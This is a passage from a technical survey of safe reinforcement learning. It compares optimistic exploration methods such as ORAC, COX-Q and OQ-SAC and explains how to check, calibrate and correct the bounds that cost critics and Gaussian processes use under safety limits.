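| Fixed obstacles, worst quarter | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| Moving obstacles, worst half | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| Moving obstacles, worst quarter | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

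Every difference between the two methods is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. With moving obstacles, both methods exceed the limit for the worst quarter, ORAC by more. For the worst half, ORAC's average is just within the limit, but its standard deviation is 3.5, so nearly half of its runs probably exceeded the limit. ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC for most of training, so optimism may speed up learning here without leading to a much better final policy.

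The results also depend on how optimistic the agent is about reward. With moving obstacles and a limit on the mean cost of the worst half of outcomes (CVaR), reward multipliers of 2, 4 and 5 gave CVaRs of 11.7, 9.6 and 13.5. Only the multiplier of 4, which the main experiments use, met the limit.

ORAC has a clearer advantage in CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent has to keep a building comfortable while drawing little electricity from the grid. Power cuts occur at random, so a cautious agent should keep its battery charged. The average cost over the worst 5% of episodes was not allowed to exceed 720. On average, both methods met this limit, WCSAC with 699.7 ± 38.7 and ORAC with 702.8 ± 25.9. ORAC's reward was −1,299 ± 57, compared with −1,418 ± 119 for WCSAC. With ten runs each, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. During power cuts, the building was outside the comfortable temperature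 range in 65% of steps with ORAC, compared with 70% with WCSAC.

### Removing the optimism

If ORAC works because of optimism, removing the shift should make the results worse. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested this with OQ-SAC, their adaptation of ORAC. They use a fixed weight on cost for each task and train the critics more often on costly steps. They require the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes to stay within 25.

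On two running tasks with a speed limit, OQ-SAC and a version without the optimistic shift both met this requirement in all three training runs. On the hopping robot, the version without the shift had a higher return (1,162 ± 398 against 877 ± 556), but three runs with such large standard deviations don't show that the shift lowers the return.

The test has two weaknesses as evidence against optimism. First, OQ-SAC shifts an action by only about 3% of its maximum value, while ORAC's shift can be several standard deviations. Second, a robot that exceeds a speed limit can become safe by slowing down a little, so it doesn't have to discover a separate safe route. The maze does require finding such a route, and the optimistic agent did much better there.

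Optimism did not solve the harder navigation tasks either. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC and two agents without optimism on four of them, and none met the cost limit of 25. The average cost of OQ-SAC's worst episodes was between 204 and 468. ORAC did much better on one of these tasks, the one with moving obstacles, but the two experiments are hard to compare because McCarthy and colleagues used shorter episodes with longer time steps, trained for five times as many steps, and looked at a less extreme part of the cost distribution.

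### Limiting the direction and length of the shift

ORAC's shift can move an agent that is already over its cost limit towards even higher cost if the reward rises fast enough in that direction. COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning), by Li and colleagues, first restricts the direction of the shift and then its length.

While the predicted cost is within the limit, the agent follows the gradient of the upper reward bound. (The paper's pseudo-code also subtracts the weighted cost gradient here.) Once the predicted cost is above the limit, the agent computes

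g = reward gradient − λ × cost gradient

from the upper reward bound and the lower cost bound. It then checks that a small step along g would neither lower the reward bound nor raise the cost bound. If either condition fails, the agent replaces g with the closest direction that satisfies both.

Suppose a car is over its cost limit. Accelerating raises the reward bound by 3 per unit and the cost bound by 1. Steering left raises the reward bound by 1 and leaves the cost bound unchanged. With λ = 1, g is 2 for acceleration and 1 for steering, so an agent that followed g would speed up and incur more cost. If the policy varies both parts of the action equally, COX-Q removes the acceleration and keeps the steering, so the reward bound still rises but the cost bound stays the same.

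Checking the lower cost bound is not enough, because it can fall while the expected cost rises. If a step raises the critics' mean by 1 and their standard deviation by 1, a lower bound with a multiplier of 3, which COX-Q uses, falls by 2. The second restriction therefore uses the mean:

- If the mean predicted cost falls along the chosen direction, the agent takes the full step that the divergence limit allows.
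- If it rises and is still below the limit, the agent shortens the step so that the prediction does not exceed the limit.
- If it rises and is already above the limit, the agent does not shift the action at all.

If the cost limit is 10 and the mean predicted cost is 9, a full step that would raise the prediction to 12 shrinks to a third of its length. The rule limits the cost that optimism adds but not the total cost, because even when the shift is zero, the agent samples an action from its learned policy, which may itself be too costly.

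Near the best policy, the gradients become small and change sign often, so the shift can turn into random noise. Li and colleagues therefore also adjust δ according to the cost of recent steps, and describe larger shifts when there is budget to spare and smaller ones when there isn't. (The printed formula would do the opposite, since it minimises δ multiplied by the unused budget.)

All of this depends on the critics predicting cost accurately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q does not effectively control the cost of exploration without enough data, especially early in training.

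### Unsafe events while learning to drive

The curves in McCarthy and colleagues' paper come from test runs of the learned policy, so they leave out the cost incurred during exploration. Li and colleagues measured this cost in a driving experiment by counting collisions and departures from the road during about half a million training steps in three simulated traffic scenarios. The ORAC-style agent uses the same critics as COX-Q, so the two agents differ mainly in how they explore.

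| Scenario | Simple Lagrangian agent | CAL | ORAC-style exploration | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

ORAC-style exploration caused about twice as many unsafe events as the simple Lagrangian agent, which has no optimistic shift. COX-Q caused about as many as the simple agent or fewer, but still more than CAL, which uses an upper cost bound. Each figure comes from a single training run, but ORAC-style exploration caused far more unsafe events than the other methods in all three scenarios.

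The extra accidents did not lead to better driving. In 2,000 test drives per scenario, the ORAC-style agent had 97 collisions when overtaking, 18 at the intersection and 28 at the T-junction, compared with 99, 12 and 21 for COX-Q. When overtaking, it also failed to finish 887 drives within the 60-second limit, while every COX-Q drive either finished in time or ended in an accident. An agent that explores optimistically can evidently still learn to be too cautious. Frequent crashes may have filled its data with high costs, though the experiment doesn't test this.

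The driving tasks provide more evidence about the benefits of limiting optimism than about the benefits of optimism itself. Li and colleagues set the cost limit to 0.01, while an accident costs 10, so the predicted cost stays above the limit throughout training. COX-Q's rule for step length then lets the agent shift its actions only when its mean predicted cost falls. The experiment also doesn't include a version with COX-Q's critics but no shift, so it cannot show whether COX-Q's exploration is better than none.

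### When costs are rare

Li and colleagues did include such a version in their other experiments, with these results:

- **Robots with a speed limit.** Both kinds of optimistic exploration raised the cost of training. COX-Q kept it below the limit, while ORAC-style exploration did not do so reliably. Most of the gain in return over older methods came from the critics, since the version without any shift had it too.
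- **Navigation among obstacles.** All three versions performed about the same.

In the navigation tasks, the reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on a task where the robot pushes an object, so COX-Q rarely corrected the direction. The predicted cost was also often above the limit early in training, which made the shifts small.

Li and colleagues conclude from the early violations in these tasks that, when costs are sparse, the main obstacle is the critics' underestimation of cost rather than the exploration rule. COX-Q's safeguards cannot correct this bias because they use the same critics. For example, suppose the limit on the cost value is 1.0 and the true value is 1.5. If the critics predict 0.6, the agent appears to have 40% of its budget left. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a multiplier of 3, the lower bound is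 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.

Li and colleagues suggest replaying costly steps more often to give the critics more examples of them. OQ-SAC already does something similar, drawing one quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest costs, but it still exceeded the limit on every navigation task. More frequent replay may therefore not be enough, although OQ-SAC also differs from COX-Q in other ways. Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that episodes with both low cost and high reward are too rare in these tasks. With moving obstacles, OQ-SAC earned a high return in some safe episodes, but only 7% of its episodes were safe.

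### Which bound for which decision

In the navigation tasks, COX-Q uses the lower bound on cost to choose the direction of exploration, the mean to limit how far it explores in that direction, and the upper bound to train the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. A similar division makes sense for other agents.

The lower bound is good for choosing what to explore, provided the agent can recover from violations and they are tolerable. It is most useful when the safe solution is far from the agent's current behaviour, as in the maze. Optimism about cost helps less when a slight change in behaviour would make the agent safe.

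The upper bound on cost is the better choice for training the policy, because critics tend to underestimate cost, and for permitting actions in a real system where a violation is serious. An agent can still be optimistic elsewhere. For example, Wendl and colleagues plan optimistically only in simulated runs, and use a pessimistic bound in the real environment to decide when the safe baseline takes over.

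The mean cost prediction is a compromise suited to limits on average cost. Even if its errors cancel out overall, it will underestimate the cost of many individual actions. Using the upper bound in COX-Q's rule for step length would be safer, but it would also restrict exploration most where the critics disagree most. Suppose the limit is 10, the mean prediction is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The mean allows a shift that adds up to 3 to the predicted cost, while an upper bound with a multiplier of 2 is already 10 and allows no increase.

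## Checking whether the bounds hold as often as they should

An upper bound is useful only if the true cost value usually lies below it. For neural network critics, no theorem gives the rate at which this happens, but researchers can measure it in a simulator by running the policy many times from the same point and comparing the average cost with the bound.

### Repeated runs from the same starting point

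The check has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy and the critics, because the true cost value changes whenever the policy does.
2. Draw a sample of state-action pairs.
3. Reset the simulator to each state, take the action, and follow the frozen policy to the end of the episode. Repeat this many times with new random numbers.
4. Average the discounted costs of these runs, called rollouts, for each pair.
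5. Count the share of pairs whose upper bound is at least as high as the average.

After the first action, the rollouts have to follow the policy whose value is being bounded. In SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, that is the safe baseline, not the learned policy.

Rollouts also have to be long enough. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, stopping after 500 steps can leave out a discounted cost of up to 0.66, while stopping after 1,000 steps leaves out at most 0.004.

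The average of the rollouts is an estimate. On the short path through the guarded maze, the true expected cost is 4.7, so an upper bound of 5 is correct. But the average of 100 rollouts exceeds 5 about a third of the time, and the check then wrongly records a failure. With 1,000 rollouts, this happens about 7% of the time. A bound of 4.4 is too low, but it appears to hold in about a third of checks with 100 rollouts. A careful check therefore also has an "undecided" category for bounds within about two standard errors of the average.

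### Bias, coverage, width and unsafe passes

Suppose the cost limit is 10, and an agent adds a margin of 1 to each of its estimates for five actions.

| Action | True cost | Estimate | Upper bound | Bound holds? | Passes the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 9 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 13 | 11 | 12 | No | No |

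The mean bias (the average of estimate minus true cost) is zero because the overestimates for the first two actions cancel the underestimates for the last two. The average upper bound (9.4) is also higher than the average true cost (8.4). Yet coverage is only 60%, so neither a zero mean bias nor a positive gap between these averages shows that the individual bounds hold.

The bounds for actions 4 and 5 are both too low, but only the bound for action 4 lets an unsafe action pass. The bound for action 5 is still above the limit, so the agent rightly rejects the action. The test catches half of the unsafe actions. A quarter of the actions that pass are unsafe, which is the risk the agent takes when it trusts a pass.

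A margin of 3 would raise coverage to 100%, but then only action 1 would pass, although actions 2 and 3 are also safe. Coverage should therefore be reported together with width. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a paper on predicting how a car's bumper beam deforms, reports both the share of time steps at which the true displacement lies within two standard deviations of the prediction and the mean width of that band. If the errors are normally distributed, the band should cover about 95% of cases. When only the upper side matters, a bound at two standard deviations should cover 97.7%.

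### Covering the average or covering a single run

A confidence interval for Q_c is meant to contain the average cost across runs, while a prediction interval is meant to contain the cost of one future run. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) draw this distinction in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* and note that most earlier work on evaluating policies from recorded data deals only with the average.

A bound on the expected cost and a prediction bound on the cost of a single run are not interchangeable. On the short path through the maze, 5 is a valid upper bound on the expected cost, but 15% of runs cost 20. A prediction bound that holds for 95% of runs therefore has to be at least 20, while one that holds for 80% of runs can be as low as 2, which is below the expected cost of 4.7.

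Counting how many single runs stay below a bound is therefore the wrong test for a bound on Q_c. In the maze, 85% of runs have a cost of at most 2, and the rest have a cost above 5. Bounds of 2 and 5 get the same score on this test, although only 5 is a valid bound.

Quantile critics, which predict the spread of costs from run to run, need a separate check. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* that a 90% prediction interval taken directly from the critic's 5% and 95% levels has no guarantee, even with unlimited data. In small problems the standard training method converges, but not necessarily to the true distribution. A bound on CVaR needs a different reference value, the average over the worst rollouts. For the worst 5%, 100 rollouts leave only five values to average.

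### Which states and actions the coverage refers to

Average coverage depends on which state-action pairs are sampled. Suppose 95% of the sampled pairs are in open corridors, where every bound holds, and 5% are near obstacles, where every bound fails. Measured coverage matches the 95% target, but the bounds fail where safety matters most. Sampling more pairs near known hazards and reporting their coverage separately reveals these failures.

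If a safety proof needs all bounds to hold at once, a single failed bound makes the whole training run a failure. Each run therefore supplies only one observation, however many states it covers. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs contain a failure takes 59 complete runs with no failures, but few researchers train an agent more than ten times.

Coverage can also be lower on the actions the agent selects than on actions drawn at random. Suppose five actions have the same true cost, each upper bound has 95% coverage, and the errors are independent. If the agent picks the action with the lowest bound, that bound is below the true cost whenever any of the five is. This happens 23% of the time, so coverage on the selected action is 77%. With ten actions it is 60%. A check on randomly drawn actions would still give 95%. Measuring the risk the agent takes therefore requires a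 sample of the actions it ends up selecting after any resampling or blocking.

### How many checks are enough

If a bound has a true coverage of p, the standard error of the measured coverage after n independent checks is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the coverage measured from 100 checks is 2.2 percentage points, so bounds that hold in 91 of 100 checks could still have a true coverage of 95%. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 475 checks, and reducing it to half a point takes 1,900.

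Rare failures require a different calculation. If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so it takes about 300 checks without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If one check fails, the number needed rises to about 475. In general, n checks without a failure show with the same confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n. The same rule applies to rollouts when the cost is a failure probability. The safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues applies a threshold of 0.0003 after a period without failures, and confirming such a low probability for one action would take about 10,000 rollouts without a failure.

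These figures are correct only if the checks are independent, but neighbouring steps of one episode have similar states and errors. If 100 checks consist of ten from each of ten episodes, and the outcomes within an episode have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 5.1 points instead of 2.2. All checks on one set of critics also share any errors from that training run, so they measure the coverage of those critics only. Other runs of the same algorithm may have higher or lower coverage.

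Checking 300 pairs with 1,000 rollouts of 400 steps each takes 120 million simulated steps, more than 200 times as many as Li and colleagues used to train their driving agents. In a problem with few states, such as the maze, solving the Bellman equation exactly gives the true cost values without rollouts. But good coverage in a maze is weak evidence that the bounds will hold as often for a robot with dozens of distance sensors.

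### What experiments with cost critics report

Several papers compare cost estimates with observed costs, but they report the average difference. Wu and colleagues, who developed CAL, plot over the course of training the estimate minus the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes, and conclude that their upper bound lies above the true value "with high confidence". The curves show that the bound is usually too high on average, but many individual bounds could still be too low, as the five actions above illustrate.

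Gao and colleagues, who developed MICE, average over 1,000 episodes to get a more precise reference value. Their curves also show the mean difference between estimated and true cost. Using more episodes reduces the noise in this measured bias, but the bias still does not measure coverage, which is how often the bound holds.

For COX-Q, Li and colleagues compare the critics' predictions with the costs in recorded test episodes. In the navigation tasks, the bias starts below zero and converges to zero. Each recorded state has only one continuation, so its observed cost is a single random outcome. Averaging over many states is enough to estimate the mean bias, but checking the bound at any one state would require repeated rollouts from it. Li and colleagues name the reliability of their uncertainty estimates as the main limitation of their work, because their critics' predictions may be too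 similar on unfamiliar inputs.

Coverage figures for neural cost critics are hard to find and may not exist. The closest measurements are of related quantities. *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2024) examines bounds on reward in one-step problems, where each observed reward can be checked against the bounds without a rollout. It compares the intervals' stated confidence levels with the share of rewards that fall inside them, and finds that estimating the reward's variance better makes the intervals more accurate.

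*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) does something similar for networks that predict from camera images how likely a robot is to stay safe. It groups similar predictions and compares those in each group with the share of cases that turned out safe. Before correction, predicted chances of safety were typically too high when above 50% and too low when below it.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closest, because it measures the coverage of 95% intervals for long-run values, though for reward rather than cost. In problems small enough for the method to store each value separately, coverage approached 95% as data accumulated. In a larger problem, where the method estimated some values by interpolating between others, coverage depended heavily on how the agent had explored. The table shows coverage for the value averaged over all starting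 states.

| Probability of choosing action 1 while exploring | Coverage, from least to most data |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1%, 35%, 94%, 94% |
| 0.85 | 80%, 94%, 95%, 94% |
| 0.90 | 25%, 30%, 28%, 29% |

Increasing exploration from 0.85 to 0.90 reduced coverage from about 94% to about 29%, and more data did not restore it. A safe reinforcement learning agent changes its exploration throughout training, so a multiplier that gives good coverage at one stage may not at another.

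### Measured failures of a common multiplier

The evidence is much better for Gaussian processes. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested the intervals used by SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system without trying dangerous settings. They generated the test functions themselves, so they knew the true value everywhere and needed no rollouts.

Their first experiment used 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements at random points between 0 and 1. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, set the width multiplier to 2, and checked on a fine grid whether the whole function lay within the bounds. On average, the function left the bounds somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, or 27%.

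This tests simultaneous coverage, since a data set counts as a failure if even one grid point is outside its interval. The share of individual points outside their intervals may be much smaller. The standard deviation of the failure count was 3,882, which is possible only if the failure rate was very high for some functions and close to zero for many others.

The design of the experiment probably explains part of this spread. All measurements are taken between 0 and 1, but the check covers an interval four times as long. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with a prior standard deviation of 1 gives a band of 0 ± 2, whatever the measurements are. A function with a norm of 10 can reach values of up to 10, and if it leaves the band there, the bound fails for practically every data set. The 27% therefore includes failures in places where an agent that moves outwards from its data might never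 go. The proven formula allows for such functions because the norm alone adds 10 to the multiplier.

In the second experiment, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe setting. They compared the fixed multiplier of 2 with a proven formula that allows a 1% failure probability, and tested the formula with three values for the norm. Final performance is measured on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

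| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 89% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 89% |
| Formula, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 77% |

With the fixed multiplier, unsafe runs were much rarer than bound violations in the first experiment. A violation does harm only if the lower safety bound is too high at a setting that SafeOpt then tries, and SafeOpt also uses a limit on how fast the function can change. Still, an average of 3.95% of runs were unsafe, about four times the failure rate that the formula permits, and on the worst function the share was more than a quarter.

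The average in the second row can be misleading. The theorem limits unsafe runs to at most 1% on each function, and although the average rate was 0.86%, the rate on the worst function was 13%. An engineer tuning one particular machine can't know beforehand whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

With the correct norm, no run was unsafe. Zero failures in 10,000 runs means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate for each function is below 0.03%. This is far below the permitted 1%, so the formula is more cautious than necessary. It prevented any exploration in 30% of runs, which may explain why practitioners avoid it. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm replaced the proven multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually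 2.

### Checks without new runs

When a rollout could injure a patient or wreck a machine, the check has to rely on recorded data. Off-policy evaluation uses episodes from an older policy to estimate the cost a new policy would incur.

Zhang, Shi and Luo prove that, when the new policy chooses at random, keeping only the recorded steps where its action matches the old policy's generally gives the wrong answer. Suppose action A costs 2 and action B costs 12. The old policy chose A 80% of the time, and the new one would choose each half the time, at an expected cost of 7. If we toss a simulated coin to pick the new policy's action at each step and keep only the records that match, A still makes up 80% of them, so their average cost is only 4.

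Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each record by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B, and the weighted average is 7, the correct value. But an action that the old policy never took has no records to weight, so its cost remains unknown.

An episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so its variance grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses the first with a probability of 60%. Each step then has a weight of 1.2 or 0.8. After 100 steps, 1,000 recorded episodes are about as informative as 20 episodes collected with the new policy. After 400 steps, a million recorded episodes are less informative than one collected with the new policy.

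*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) uses such estimates to test a new policy before running it. The agent has to earn, in total, at least a fixed share of what a known baseline would have earned. It computes a lower bound on the reward of the policies it has used and the new one, and runs the baseline if the bound is too low. To limit the variance of the estimate, it pools the episodes of all earlier policies and caps large weights.

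Capping the weights biases value estimates downward when rewards and costs are non-negative. A low reward estimate is cautious, but a low cost estimate makes a policy look safer than it is. In the example with A and B, capping the weights at 1.5 reduces the estimated cost from 7 to 4.6. An upper bound on cost therefore needs a margin for this bias as well as for the variance.

The proven margins can be too wide to use. In a task where a car must climb out of a valley, Daoudi and colleagues capped the margin at 20, although the baseline's whole return was only 17. The agent's return still never fell below the required minimum in the reported runs, which suggests that the original margin was wider than necessary. However, the proof doesn't cover the capped margin.

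For larger problems, Daoudi and colleagues use fitted Q-evaluation, which avoids the product of weights by training a new critic on the recorded data for the one policy being tested. They measure uncertainty either by retraining the critic on resampled versions of the data or by measuring how much five critics disagree. On simulated running and hopping robots, the pessimistic estimates from the five critics were still too favourable, and the agent reliably stayed above its required total only after the researchers tightened the requirement by an additional factor.

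The same weakness limits fitted Q-evaluation as a check on a cost critic. If the new critic learns from the same replay buffer with the same kind of Bellman target, it can repeat the error it is supposed to detect. Holding some complete episodes out of training gives a more independent test, but it still cannot reveal hazards that no recorded episode contains.

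## Correcting bounds that are too narrow or too wide

If a check shows that 95% bounds hold only 80% of the time, the simplest correction is to measure the errors on data held out of training and widen the bounds to match. The same measurement can show that bounds are wider than necessary. Either way, the held-out data have to resemble the situations the agent will meet next, and correcting the bounds can change which situations those are.

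### Recalibrating a learned model

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of correction to models that predict the next state, building on a 2018 method by Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon. The agent sets aside some of its recorded transitions as a calibration set and trains the model on the rest. For each calibration transition, it finds the actual next state's quantile level in the predicted distribution. It then calculates the share of transitions that fall below each level and fits an increasing curve that converts predicted levels into these observed shares.

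Suppose 80% of the actual positions lie below the model's 95% level, and 95% lie below its 99.5% level. The corrected model uses the old 99.5% level as its new 95% level, which requires no retraining. If the predictions are normal distributions, this raises the width multiplier from 1.64 to 2.58.

Recalibration needs only held-out transitions. With enough of them, stated probabilities match observed frequencies on average over data of the same kind. Malik and colleagues correct each state variable separately, because correcting the joint distribution is computationally intractable without approximations.

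Recalibration gave encouraging results in tests from 2019. One test used an algorithm that picks the option with the highest upper reward bound, assuming that reward is linear in the known features. Recalibration made no difference on artificial data that fit this assumption, but it raised the reward on four real datasets, in one case from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. On a simulated running task, a recalibrated model came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed.

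A third test, on ordering perishable goods for a supermarket, shows that recalibration can improve an agent's overall objective but worsen part of it. The agent had to minimise the sum of wasted units and unmet demand. Recalibration reduced this sum from 20,506 to 16,793, or by 18% (the paper's text gives 14%). Unmet demand nearly halved, but waste rose from 3,148 units to 7,466. None of the experiments had a cost limit, but if waste had been a cost with its own limit, the better-calibrated model could have led the agent to exceed it.

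Later work on safe exploration often assumes a calibrated model without calibrating it. For example, the safety theorem for SOOPER requires a calibrated model, but in the experiments Wendl and colleagues tune a penalty weight instead of calibrating the model. Recalibration would not fully satisfy the theorem either, because it only makes intervals hold at the right rate on average, while the theorem requires them to hold everywhere at once.

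### From one step to a whole episode

Even a perfectly calibrated model of single steps can give wrong cost values. Suppose a robot uses two corridors equally often, and the model predicts a 10% chance of collision in each. The true chance is 0% in one and 20% in the other. The model is calibrated because collisions occur in 10% of the cases where it predicts a 10% chance. But under a limit of 15%, the robot would accept both corridors, including the one where the true chance is 20%.

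Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value of a policy, but they define this value as an average over the states the policy visits in the long run. That average equals the mean reward per step divided by 1 − γ. It can be right even if the model's value for every state is wrong, as with the two corridors.

The error in a total cost also depends on how the errors at different steps are correlated. Suppose the errors in the predicted cost of a step have a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a margin of ±0.2 covers about 95% of steps. If the errors are independent, the total error over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1, and ±2 covers it 95% of the time. If the error instead comes from something that stays the same for a whole episode, such as how slippery the floor is, the total error has a standard deviation of 10, and ±2 covers it only 16% of the time. A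 calibration set that pools single steps from many episodes has the same distribution of errors in both cases.

### Adding the 95th smallest error

Conformal prediction can avoid this problem by measuring errors in the long-run cost itself. Suppose we freeze the policy and the critic, run 99 independent episodes, and record each episode's observed cost minus the cost predicted at its start. We then add the 95th smallest of these errors to the next prediction. If that error is 3 and the critic predicts 6, the upper bound is 9.

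This bound covers the cost of a new episode with at least 95% probability. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 old and new errors. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it is one of the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. In general, for a failure probability of δ and n held-out errors, the margin is the error with rank (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 held-out errors, and a 99.9% bound needs at least 999.

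The argument doesn't require normally distributed errors or an accurate critic. If every critic in an ensemble underestimates the cost by 5, they may not disagree at all, but the held-out errors will be around 5 and the margin will account for them.

However, this is a prediction bound for a single run, not a bound on the expected cost Q_c. It would be 20 for the short path through the guarded maze, so it would block that path even though the path's expected cost is within the limit of 5. To bound Q_c, each held-out error would have to come from the average of many rollouts.

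The 95% is also an average over starting states and possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points, compared with about 0.7 points for a set of 999.

### When the next error is of a different kind

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new error with any old one doesn't change the joint distribution of the errors. A learning agent can violate this requirement in two ways.

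First, the agent's policy changes. Suppose 5% of the calibration episodes passed close to obstacles, and the margin covers every episode except these, so coverage is 95%. If a new policy takes a shortcut past the obstacles in half of its episodes, coverage falls to 50%, even though the critic and the margin are the same.

Second, steps from the same episode depend on each other. If the agent takes all 99 errors from one episode without a crash, every error is small, and the margin doesn't reflect the errors in episodes with a crash. If crashes happen in 15% of episodes, the agent will calibrate on a crash-free episode 85% of the time. Taking each error from a different episode solves this, but it requires 99 episodes instead of one.

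Gan and colleagues address both problems, as well as a third one, which is that the agent never observes a complete return in a task with no fixed end. They replace the complete return with a pseudo-return, which consists of k observed rewards plus γ^k times a draw from a learned distribution of the remaining return. They draw calibration samples at random from a buffer to reduce the dependence between steps, giving more weight to samples that the policy under evaluation would be more likely to produce. They repeat this 50 times and combine the resulting intervals.

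For a 90% interval and a large calibration set, they prove that

coverage ≥ 90% − ½ × (average error in the sampling weights) − √(2LWγ^k)

L is the highest density that the true return distribution reaches, and W measures how far the learned distribution is from the true one in the worst state. If the weights are exact, L = 0.2, W = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the guaranteed coverage is 50% for k = 1 and 64% for k = 5. Many safe exploration experiments use γ = 0.99, and the agent would need k = 111 observed steps for the same 64%. But if the policy has changed, the weight of a sample is a product over all k steps, so a large k makes the weights much harder to estimate.

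With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, the learned part of the pseudo-return has a weight of γ^k ≈ 0.95. If the critics underestimate the cost far in the future, the pseudo-return will contain most of the same error, much as a Bellman target does. The conformal step will then underestimate the critics' error.

Gan and colleagues tested 90% intervals on a two-state problem and a continuous-state problem, both with γ = 0.8 and 30 steps per recorded episode. Coverage was close to 90% for every k from 1 to 5, with and without a change of policy. Intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles covered too few returns. Longer observed stretches made the intervals wider. Coverage was also close to 90% in Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley.

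These are good results for evaluating a fixed policy, but the policy changes were small. In the two-state problem, for example, the probability of leaving the first state rose from 0.4 to 0.5. The tests also used rewards rather than costs. A cost that counts collisions usually has a positive probability of being exactly zero, so it has no density, and the theorem does not apply to it. Returns in Mountain Car are discrete too, which suggests that the method can work even where the theorem does not apply.

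### UNIQ and the scale of disagreement

Upadhyay uses a conformal step for a different purpose in UNIQ, his method for learning from a fixed dataset. He wants to make the disagreement between value networks comparable across tasks, so that the agent can be more pessimistic where data are scarce.

UNIQ holds out 20% of the data and computes a one-step error for each held-out transition, the absolute value of

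reward + γ × value of next state − value of current state

The scale q is the 90th percentile of these errors. The agent divides the networks' standard deviation in a state by q and uses the result, u, to choose an expectile for that state. An expectile is a weighted average that equals the ordinary mean at level 0.5. At level 0.9, outcomes above the expectile count nine times as much as outcomes below it. In most tasks the level ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. It is 0.87 for u = 0.5, 0.70 for u = 1 and 0.53 for u = 1.5, so the agent values a state less optimistically when the networks disagree more.

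The conformal guarantee is only that at least 90% of new one-step errors from the same dataset will be below q. It does not make the value estimates or standard deviations valid bounds. Upadhyay describes q as a scale factor rather than a guarantee for individual states. Dividing by q also cannot correct an error that all the networks share. If they agree on a wrong value, u is zero and the agent is at its most optimistic.

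UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine simulated walking, hopping and running tasks, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning, the method it extends. It scored higher on all nine, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. A method with a much larger ensemble scored 92.9 but used about ten times as much memory. Upadhyay did not measure coverage.

It isn't clear how much the conformal step contributed. The score on one hopping task fell from 59.3 to 16.1 without it, but the multiplier on the networks' disagreement also changed from 0 to 1. With a multiplier of 1 in both versions, the score was 13.7 with the step and 16.1 without it. The average over four tasks was 48.0 with it and 45.2 without it, from one training run each.

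### Gaussian processes without a guessed multiplier

SafeOpt loses its safety when a constant such as 2 replaces its proven multiplier. Three newer algorithms are designed to restore that safety, and each requires different prior knowledge.

Real-β-SafeOpt, by Fiedler and colleagues, keeps the original algorithm and computes the multiplier after every measurement:

β = B + (R/√v) × √(ln det(I + K/v) + 2 ln(1/δ))

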